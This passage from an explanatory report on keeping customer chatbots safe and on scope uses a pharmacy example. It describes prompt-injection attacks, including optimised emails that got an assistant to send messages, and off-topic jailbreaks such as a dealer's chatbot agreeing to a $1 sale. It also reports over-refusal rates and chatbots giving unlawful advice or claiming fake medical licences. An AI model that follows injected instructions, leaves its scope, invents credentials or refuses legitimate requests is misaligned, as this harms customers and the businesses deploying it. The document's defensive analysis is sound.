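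Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, its estimated cost was 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with label checks. The researchers had not tried to reduce Prudentia's cost.

### What the labels leave open

FIDES restricts direct flows of data but not what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant emails the courier only when a parcel contains a controlled drug. Even an empty email then reveals that the parcel contains one. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider a stricter rule impractical. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) is more critical and argues that such leaks can be made efficient, so an attacker might extract far more than an occasional hint. The pharmacy can avoid this kind of leak by not letting health information determine whether the assistant sends an outside message.

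FIDES and Prudentia also assume that the user is trustworthy. That is reasonable for Priya but not for the pharmacy's public chatbot, since anyone can open an account. Labels can protect Anna from instructions hidden in a courier's note, but protecting other customers from Anna depends on the access token tied to her account. The labels also do not catch mistakes that occur when the model misunderstands a request and no attacker is involved.

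### Whether agents will always be open to injection

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In the first, Anna has asked the courier to leave her parcel with a neighbour, and the courier's note says so. In the second, a thief has written the same note. An agent that receives the same information in both must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It wrongly obeys the thief with probability *p* and wrongly refuses Anna with probability 1 − *p*, and

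*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more, however capable the model is.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit and add that verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, if the pharmacy sends a code to Anna's phone, the thief's note no longer looks the same as hers. Their case for "always" also assumes that attackers can invent endless contexts while each verification method covers only some of them.

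This premise is weaker for an agent with few tools, because the developer can put a check on each action instead of judging the reason given for it. The address tool can require Anna's code regardless of what is in the note, so the thief gains nothing by inventing a better reason. The premise is much stronger for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer, because nobody can list its actions in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* makes a similar distinction. It considers reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current models, and looks instead for narrower agents that are still useful.

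Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well attackers can exploit claims that an agent cannot check. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The assistant was supposed to read emails but not send any. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The best emails also worked unchanged against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

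The set-up favoured the attacker. The system prompt told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user, and the assistant could not check who had said what. The proof requires these conditions, so the experiment shows how much harm they allow but not how often they occur. Newer models should resist more of these emails, although progress on injection benchmarks may not carry over fully to such attacks. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, despite its record score on the injection benchmark.

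Clear instructions help when the problem is confusion rather than deception. In another of their experiments, an email thread contained a permitted internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The pharmacy should therefore state both what its assistant may do and what it may not do.

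The proof also gives equal weight to believing a false note and refusing a genuine one, while a company can choose the error that costs it less. Suppose one in 1,000 couriers' notes is false, and refusing a genuine note costs £1 in staff time. Refusing every note then costs an average of about £1 per note. Believing every note costs an average of 2p per note if a false one can obtain only a £20 delivery credit, but £5 if it can result in medicine going to a stranger, a harm the pharmacy puts at £5,000. Thieves would send more false notes once they learned that they worked, so the pharmacy would need to keep counting them even for the small credits.

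## Keeping a customer chatbot to its job

An assistant's *scope* is the set of requests that the company deployed it to handle. A customer can usually get an out-of-scope answer just by asking, without the hidden text that the attacks in the previous section relied on. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that should only explain the software. If the assistant recommends a treatment, it may breach professional rules even if the recommendation is sound.

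### Chatbots that went off topic

In December 2023, a software engineer called Chris White was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer in California, when he noticed that its chatbot was "powered by ChatGPT". He told Business Insider that he asked it the least relevant question he could think of, and it wrote him a Python script. His screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot too. In the best-known exchange, it agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and called this a legally binding offer. According to Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar*, the customer had given it that wording. The dealer did not honour the offer.

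The chatbot also became known for promoting a rival, though the evidence is thin. The headline of The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* says the chatbot recommended Fords, but the article, which relies on users' screenshots, says only that it "appeared to recommend" the Ford F-150 as a capable truck.

Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack it that weekend. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath says the chatbot thwarted all of them and never shared the dealer's data. The claim that it thwarted every attempt is hard to reconcile with the screenshots unless "hack" means stealing data. But Business Insider looked at some of the logs and found that the chatbot had often refused silly requests.

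A month later, a customer of the delivery firm DPD was trying to find a missing parcel. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes how DPD's chatbot failed to connect him with a person, then wrote a poem about its uselessness and swore when he asked it to. When he asked for better delivery firms, it called DPD slow and unreliable and said it would never recommend the company. The reply quoted in HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* names no competitor. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

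DPD's chatbot had already failed to help a customer find a missing parcel when it wrote a poem criticising the company. A topic filter would have spared DPD the embarrassment, but it would not have helped the customer find the parcel or reach someone to ask about it.

In March 2026, users found that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer programming questions, and Chipotle then restricted it. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) calls this a minor embarrassment but warns that free coding help could have cost the company a lot in model fees. A law professor quoted in Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* thinks it did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

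A month earlier, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had started telling customers about its "mother". According to CX Foundation, Woolworths said the likely cause was a script that staff had written to make the assistant more personable. A filter on customers' questions would not have caught this, because the assistant raised the subject without being asked.

### Writing the scope

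The system prompt "only answer questions about our pharmacy" leaves difficult cases to the model. For example, a question about ibuprofen is arguably about the pharmacy.

The help desk of the RCSB Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, sets a more detailed scope for its assistant. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) lists what the assistant accepts, including greetings and questions about submitting structures, validation reports and data formats. The assistant declines sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam. If a question is legitimate but the documents don't answer it, the assistant says so and tells the user how to reach the support team.

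The list of declined messages resembles the messages a public inbox receives. The pharmacy can write its own list by sorting a few hundred old customer messages into those the assistant should answer, those it should refuse and those it should hand over to staff. The borderline messages are the most useful because they show where the rules are unclear.

| Customer's message | Outcome | What the assistant does |
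|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Answer | Looks up the order |
| "Are you a robot?" | Answer | Says that it is an automated assistant |
| "My blood pressure tablets are late" | Answer | Gives the delivery status; the question is about delivery, although it mentions a medicine |
| "Can I take these with ibuprofen?" | Hand over | Connects the customer to a pharmacist and gives no opinion |
| "My insulin arrived warm. Can I have a refund?" | Answer and hand over | Starts the refund and asks a pharmacist to advise on the insulin |
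| "Your service is terrible" | Answer and hand over | Checks for a problem with the order and offers to pass on a complaint |
| "Write a poem about my parcel" | Refuse | Says what it can help with |

The third and fourth rows show why a list of forbidden words would not work. Qian, Qi and colleagues found in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) that the hardest requests to recognise as out of scope are those close to the assistant's own subject. A phone shop's assistant can easily reject a sentence about stars in a galaxy, but a question about the newest Samsung Galaxy is harder to reject if the developer hasn't prepared an answer. Similarly, the pharmacy's assistant can reject a request for Python code more easily than a question about ibuprofen.

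Businesses often judge a chatbot by its *containment rate*, the share of conversations it doesn't pass to a person. By that measure, the pharmacy's assistant does better if it answers the ibuprofen question itself. The pharmacy should therefore leave required handovers out of the calculation.

### Questions about competitors

The simplest rule would ban any mention of other companies, but this could mislead customers. If a medicine is out of stock and the assistant says only that it will arrive in ten days, a patient may think there is no choice but to wait. A better rule for the pharmacy might read:

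- State facts about our own prices, stock and delivery, including unfavourable ones.
- Do not recommend, rank or criticise other companies.
- If a customer asks for a comparison, say that you cannot make one and that other pharmacies may have different prices or stock.
- Do not say or imply that we are the cheapest, the best or the only source, unless staff have approved the statement.

With this rule, the assistant can tell the patient that another pharmacy may have the medicine and offer to connect them to a pharmacist. It doesn't name a pharmacy, partly because anything the model learned in training about competitors may be out of date. If the company wants to offer price comparisons, staff can prepare a dated table and code can display it unchanged.

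The first line also deals with questions about the pharmacy itself. The DPD chatbot's insults were out of place, but a rule against saying anything negative could lead an assistant to deny that a parcel is lost. DPD's customer needed a negative answer such as "I can't find your parcel, and here is how to reach our staff."

### How well models keep to a scope

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested 20 models with downloadable weights and six commercial ones. Each model played 21 assistants, among them a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. A system prompt told it which requests to accept and which to refuse, with examples and a standard reply for anything out of scope. Each assistant then received three sets of questions:

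- 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked
- 3,351 direct off-topic questions, taken from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the same 3,351 questions in disguise, after another model had reworded them to look like the assistant's normal business without changing the answer

The open models answered all of this in English, Chinese and Hindi, so each received 211,113 disguised questions. The results for the commercial models cover only English.

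The score combines the percentage of in-scope questions accepted, *A*, with the average of the two refusal rates, *R*, as a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Qwen-3 235B, a large Chinese model, accepted 99.05% of the in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the direct off-topic questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones, an average of 64.01%. Its score is therefore

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

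A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. But averaging the refusal rates for direct and disguised off-topic questions can hide a serious weakness. A model that accepted every in-scope question, refused every direct off-topic question and failed to refuse any disguised one would still score 66.7. Qwen-3 scored 77.77 despite failing to refuse 71% of the disguised questions.

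The table gives the English results as percentages, apart from the score.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Direct off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
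| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 | 81.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.5 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 75.0 | 70.1 | 6.0 | 50.5 |
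| Phi-4-mini | 67.2 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 93.3 | 39.4 | 10.8 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

The study also tested six other sizes of Qwen-3. Larger versions did not reliably score higher. The 8B version scored 79.3, slightly more than the 235B version. In the seven Qwen models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning lowered the average score from 55 to 44 but raised the 30B model's score from 65 to 89. A developer should therefore test the exact model and settings that customers will use.

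The 12 open models in the table refused an average of 26% of the disguised questions in English, 34% in Chinese and 44% in Hindi. Translation may have spoiled some of the disguises. Some models also refused more of everything in Hindi, where Mistral 24B accepted only 49% of in-scope questions. (The published Chinese and Hindi scores for Gemma and Phi do not fit the paper's own formula, so the refusal rates are a safer guide.)

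Answering one off-topic question could also make a chatbot more likely to answer others. Llama 3.3 70B, set up as the human resources helper, refused 99.6% of direct off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. Mistral 24B still refused more than 99%, but all five models in this experiment became worse at refusing further disguised questions. If a check finds that the pharmacy's assistant has answered something off topic, the application could remove that exchange from the history before the next message.

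The benchmark is probably a poor guide to how an assistant would handle Anna's ibuprofen question. Its off-topic questions come from exams, so most are far from the assistant's subject. Qian and colleagues found that off-topic questions close to the subject are the hardest to recognise.

All these models are also at least a year old, and newer benchmarks measure slightly different things. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within set limits when breaking them would help complete a task. It found large differences between models of almost equal ability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will stay within its scope better. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models risky requests without setting any company scope. Advice in heavily regulated fields was among the lowest-scoring categories, with many models scoring below 0.10 on a scale where 0 means the model fully complied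 with the request and 1 means it refused. Many models will therefore give such advice unless the application stops them.

### Two reminders and their cost

Lei and colleagues suspected that the user's message, which comes last, weakens the effect of the system prompt, so they tried adding one of two reminders after that message. *Q-ground* asks the model to reduce the question to its simplest form and then respond, which tends to expose a disguised question. *P-ground* tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond.

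| Model | Score: no reminder | Q-ground | P-ground | In-scope accepted: no reminder | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 96.7% | 81.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 99.6% | 91.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 84.6% | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Phi-4 | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 95.1% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
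| Mistral 24B | 80.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 73.1% | 76.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 | 57.5 | 51.2 | 73.7% | 92.7% | 37.1% |

(The paper's text mixes up the two reminders for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but its tables agree with the score formula.)

P-ground made Llama 3.3 one of the best models in the study with almost no loss of helpfulness. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions from 37% to 94%, but the model then turned away 43% of the questions it should have answered. This *over-refusal* was worse in other languages for some models. In Hindi, P-ground cut Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions from 67% to 19%. Lei and colleagues conclude that the reminders strengthen refusals "without materially compromising helpfulness", which is true of GPT-5 but not of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Mistral.

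A reminder takes a minute to add, so it is worth trying. The pharmacy should test it on ordinary customer questions in every language its customers use.

### Prompts, classifiers, training and approved answers

A *topic classifier* is a separate program that decides whether a message is in scope before the main model answers. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built classifiers for companies that don't yet have real customer messages to train them on. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off topic, and trained two small models on part of this set. Each classifier reads the system prompt as well as the message, so it can work for an assistant it wasn't trained on.

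On 17,201 synthetic test pairs, the better of two classifiers caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off topic. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. On harmful prompts from other collections, the same classifier caught 74% to 83%, while the other classifier caught 86% to 99%. Results on synthetic messages therefore may not predict results on real ones. The classifiers take about 0.03 seconds per message on modest hardware.

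A company can also train the main model to stay on topic. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) generated 1,080 conversations and inserted distracting messages. For example, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. After training on these conversations, a 43-billion-parameter model turned away 99% of distractions, up from 23%, in a subject area it had not trained on. GPT-4 Turbo turned away 74% without the training.

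The scoring looked for phrases from a standard refusal, and the training had taught the model those phrases, so part of the gain may come from matching the wording. The trained models did slightly worse on distractions written by people, and the general-purpose models did much worse. Training also ties the company to one model, whereas the company can keep a separate classifier when it changes models.

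*Approved answers* restrict an assistant most. Staff write the replies and the software only chooses among them, so it can't write a poem or offer to sell a car for $1. The effort goes into writing good answers. CX Foundation describes a bank whose knowledge base of 15,000 articles was unusable, so 50 of its best customer service staff spent three months rewriting the answers.

The software can still choose the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues worked on assistants that match each message to one of a fixed list of requests. Their best method recognised 79% of unsupported requests across several test collections. When such an assistant misses an unsupported request, the customer may get an approved answer to a different question.

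The pharmacy can combine these methods. Approved answers suit subjects where the wording matters, such as competitors and the handover to a pharmacist. A classifier can flag questions about medicines, and the system prompt can cover the rest. Fine-tuning is probably not worth the effort for an assistant with three jobs.

### When almost every message is in scope

Like an agent that stops when unsure, a topic filter can turn away many customers, because most real messages are legitimate. If the pharmacy receives 100,000 messages and 2% are off topic, a filter that detects 95% of off-topic messages and has a 3% false alarm rate will

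- catch 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900 off-topic messages
- wrongly block 98,000 × 0.03 = 2,940 legitimate ones.

About 61% of the blocked messages then come from customers with a legitimate question. To block fewer legitimate messages than off-topic ones, the filter would need a false alarm rate below 1.9%.

The figures from Chua and colleagues need the same correction, because half of their test messages were off topic. With equal halves, the false alarm rate is

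detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision,

where precision is the share of flagged messages that really are off topic. The next table applies these rates to the pharmacy's 100,000 messages.

| Method | Off-topic messages caught, of 2,000 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 98,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Better trained classifier | 1,980 | about 980 |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 1,980 | about 5,100 |
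| GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse | 1,940 | about 6,100 |
| GPT-4o mini with an instruction to refuse | 1,820 | about 15,700 |

These models are old and the published rates are rounded, so the 980 could be anywhere from about 490 to 1,500. Even so, the trained classifier's precision falls from 99% in the test to about 67% in the pharmacy.

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to block a customer wrongly and how much harm an off-topic answer would do. If each wrongly blocked customer takes up £3 of staff time, the first filter costs £8,820 to stop 1,900 off-topic answers, or £4.64 each. That is far too much to spend on stopping a harmless answer, such as a poem, but it may be worth paying to stop advice about a dose.

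The pharmacy can therefore treat the two kinds of message differently. When the classifier flags a possible medical question, the assistant offers to connect the customer to a pharmacist, so a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a refusal. When it flags a possible off-topic request that is harmless, the assistant can ask whether the message is about an order. If this helps nine in ten of the 2,940 wrongly flagged customers, 294 are left without help.

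### How much a harmless answer matters

Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". They say a model that can't recognise an obviously unrelated question can't be trusted to follow subtler rules, and they cite the case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's advice. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, disagrees. He told Business Insider that normal shoppers ask about brake lights and service appointments, and that anyone who wants to can get a chatbot to do silly tricks. CX Foundation likewise sees no serious crisis of trust unless the chatbot's answer involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

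Some evidence supports Lei and colleagues. In their own experiment, a model that had answered one disguised question was more likely to answer others. For The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, a reporter asked the website chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party. The chatbot answered and also responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt.

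But their results also suggest that how well a model refuses direct off-topic questions poorly predicts how well it refuses disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the direct questions but 78% of the disguised ones, while Llama 3.3 did well on the direct questions and very badly on the disguised ones. Air Canada's chatbot is also a weak example of out-of-scope advice, because the customer's question about the airline's own fares was in scope and a topic filter would have let it through.

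How much a harmless slip matters depends on what enforces the chatbot's other limits. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes a poem. If only another sentence in the same system prompt stops it from giving advice about doses, the developers should test that rule the same day. If a separate check sends medical questions to a pharmacist and code restricts the assistant to Anna's account, they can wait until the next release to stop it from writing poems.

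## Advice and promises a company must answer for

A chatbot can stay on topic and still give an answer that costs a customer money or harms their health. The kind of statement it makes largely determines how the company should prevent such harm and whether it must compensate the customer.

### Terms, information and advice

Some statements describe the company's own *terms*, such as its prices, delivery times and refund rules. The company sets these, so it has little excuse for misstating them. *General information* is the same for everyone, like the storage instructions in a medicine's leaflet. *Personal advice* is tailored to one customer's health, money or legal position.

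A developer can tell information from advice by checking whether the right answer could change depending on who asks. "How should I store ibuprofen?" has the same answer for everyone, but the answer to "Can I take it with my tablets?" depends on the tablets and on the customer's other medicines and illnesses. The wording of a question can mislead, because "Can I keep some of my waiters' tips?" sounds personal but may have the same legal answer for every employer.

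A conversation can also move from one kind of request to another. If Anna asks for the maximum daily dose printed on a packet of ibuprofen, she wants information. If she adds that she has kidney disease, she needs advice, and if she adds that she has already taken twice that dose, she needs urgent help. Software that sorts questions must therefore read the whole conversation, not just the newest message.

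### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known dispute over what a chatbot said about a company's terms. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, decided the case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

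The tribunal treated the claim as one of *negligent misrepresentation*. The customer had to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted it.
3. The company was careless. Air Canada could not explain why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.
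4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was correct.
5. The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the website.

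Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The damages should probably have been C$670.88. The tribunal's own itemised fares and taxes add up differently from its totals, and the two slips cost Moffatt C$20.)

The ruling is well known but narrow. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt represented themselves, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted contract could have protected it.

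The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked either. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month, so the chatbot may well have followed a script. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a generative chatbot.

Customers can claim on this basis only if they reasonably relied on the chatbot's statement. Someone who dictates an absurd offer to a chatbot, as in the $1 Chevrolet case, would have trouble showing that they reasonably believed it.

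The pharmacy can avoid Air Canada's contradiction by storing each rule once and having both the website and the assistant display that text. It should also decide in advance when staff will honour a wrong answer. If the assistant tells Anna that she has 30 days to return a thermometer but the limit is 14, accepting the thermometer will cost less than disputing the return. Staff should correct the stored text the same day, because other customers may have received the same answer.

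### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot to explain its rules to business owners, as part of its MyCity digital services project. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it confidently gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also got the minimum wage wrong and told users that a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

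A topic filter would have let these questions through, because the chatbot was meant to answer them. Most also have one correct answer, which an official could have written and approved in advance.

The city kept the chatbot running but added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would accept. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

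Kevin Kim, the official responsible for small businesses, knew of the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that he mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." It is harder for a city to compensate a tenant turned away by a landlord who followed the city chatbot's advice than for an airline to repay a customer the difference between two fares.

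### How a scripted chatbot began giving diet tips

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, built by researchers with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). It was supposed to choose only from replies that experts had written. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa gave her weight-loss tips, including a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA disabled the chatbot on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the association screenshots.

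Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative question-and-answer feature in 2022. NEDA says that nobody told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. Cass's chief executive says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Either way, the public was using a different system from the one experts had tested. The pharmacy's contract with its chatbot supplier should require notice before any change to the model or its features, and the developers should repeat their tests before customers get the new version.

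A script would not have prevented every problem. In October 2022 another eating disorder specialist had complained that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. Cass says that text was prewritten, but a psychologist who led the original research team denies that her team wrote it. Approved answers therefore need a named author and a review by someone who knows the readers. Maxwell said that the weight-loss figures "might sound benign to the general listener". They were dangerous because of who was asking, and everyone Tessa was built for was at similar risk.

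### Chatbots that pose as professionals

Several American states have passed laws against software that presents itself as a licensed professional. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) became law in October 2025 and, according to the California Board of Psychology, has applied since 1 January 2026. It prohibits any term in an AI product's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed human is providing the health advice. It covers companies that deploy a system as well as those that develop it, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. An assistant that introduced itself as "Emma, your pharmacist" would probably break this law. The law does not cover a wrong dose stated by an assistant that plainly calls itself software, although other laws might.

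Mental health has the strictest rules. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, after similar ones in Illinois and Nevada in 2025. The new laws differ considerably, with Vermont barring AI from delivering mental health services on its own, while Tennessee's law concerns systems that claim to be qualified mental health professionals.

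Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counts twelve state chatbot laws enacted by mid-2026. Ten of them require operators to detect signs of self-harm or another mental health crisis and respond appropriately, for instance by referring the user to a crisis line. Many of these laws take effect in 2027, so a company designing an assistant now should plan for them.

Older licensing laws may also apply to chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a character described as a doctor of psychiatry told a state investigator that it could assess whether medication might help his depression. It also claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The state's Medical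 Practice Act lets the state seek an order stopping unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was hurt. No court had ruled on these allegations when Manatt Health published its tracker.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested companion and role-playing chatbots and found that chatbots on five websites besides Character.AI gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. A reporter had chosen or created doctor characters for the test, so the results don't show how often a shop's assistant would invent a qualification.

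OpenAI faces similar claims in California. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit over advice on treating mental health problems. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

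New York is considering a broader rule, which would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025). The bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, so the pharmacy should not treat it as law.

### Financial advice in Britain

Many countries let only authorised firms give personal recommendations about investments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces this rule in Britain. Its published position is that people who consult a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT are not receiving regulated financial advice. Gareth Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

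*A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a review by the FCA's Sheldon Mills suggested examining whether general-purpose models need regulation. Mills also noted that a chatbot's recommendations may start to look like regulated advice when they are personal and keep adapting to the user, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. In October 2026, an FCA board member said that the boundary was becoming blurred, as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA responded that month by urging AI providers to explain the limits of their chatbots' guidance and by planning tests of how firms use the technology. Neither step creates binding rules.

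A bank's own assistant is in a different position from ChatGPT, because a bank needs permission to give regulated advice whether an employee or a program gives it. New binding rules cover *targeted support*, a service between general information and personal advice in which firms suggest options designed for groups of customers with similar circumstances. According to the FCA's *PS25/22*, the rules took effect on 6 April 2026, and firms must apply for permission to offer targeted support. The FCA introduced the service because it estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance serve about 23 million people poorly.

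Mistakes in general information can also be expensive. PYMNTS cites a report in The Guardian that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave users £25,000 as the amount they could put into an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, so a user who followed the answer would have broken the tax rules. The report doesn't establish how often this error happens, and it concerns general chatbots rather than a bank's assistant. A bank can prevent this particular error by having code insert the current limit from a table that staff maintain.

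### Consumer protection and liability

General consumer law applies to chatbots even though it does not mention them. In the United States, state attorneys general are using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices, and the competition regulator can fine a company that uses them up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

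State bills that would settle who pays when an AI tool causes harm have made less progress. Manatt Health counts about 20 in 2026, none of which had passed by mid-year. For now, a customer with a complaint like Moffatt's must rely mostly on older rules about negligence, contracts and misleading statements.

### What disclaimers achieve

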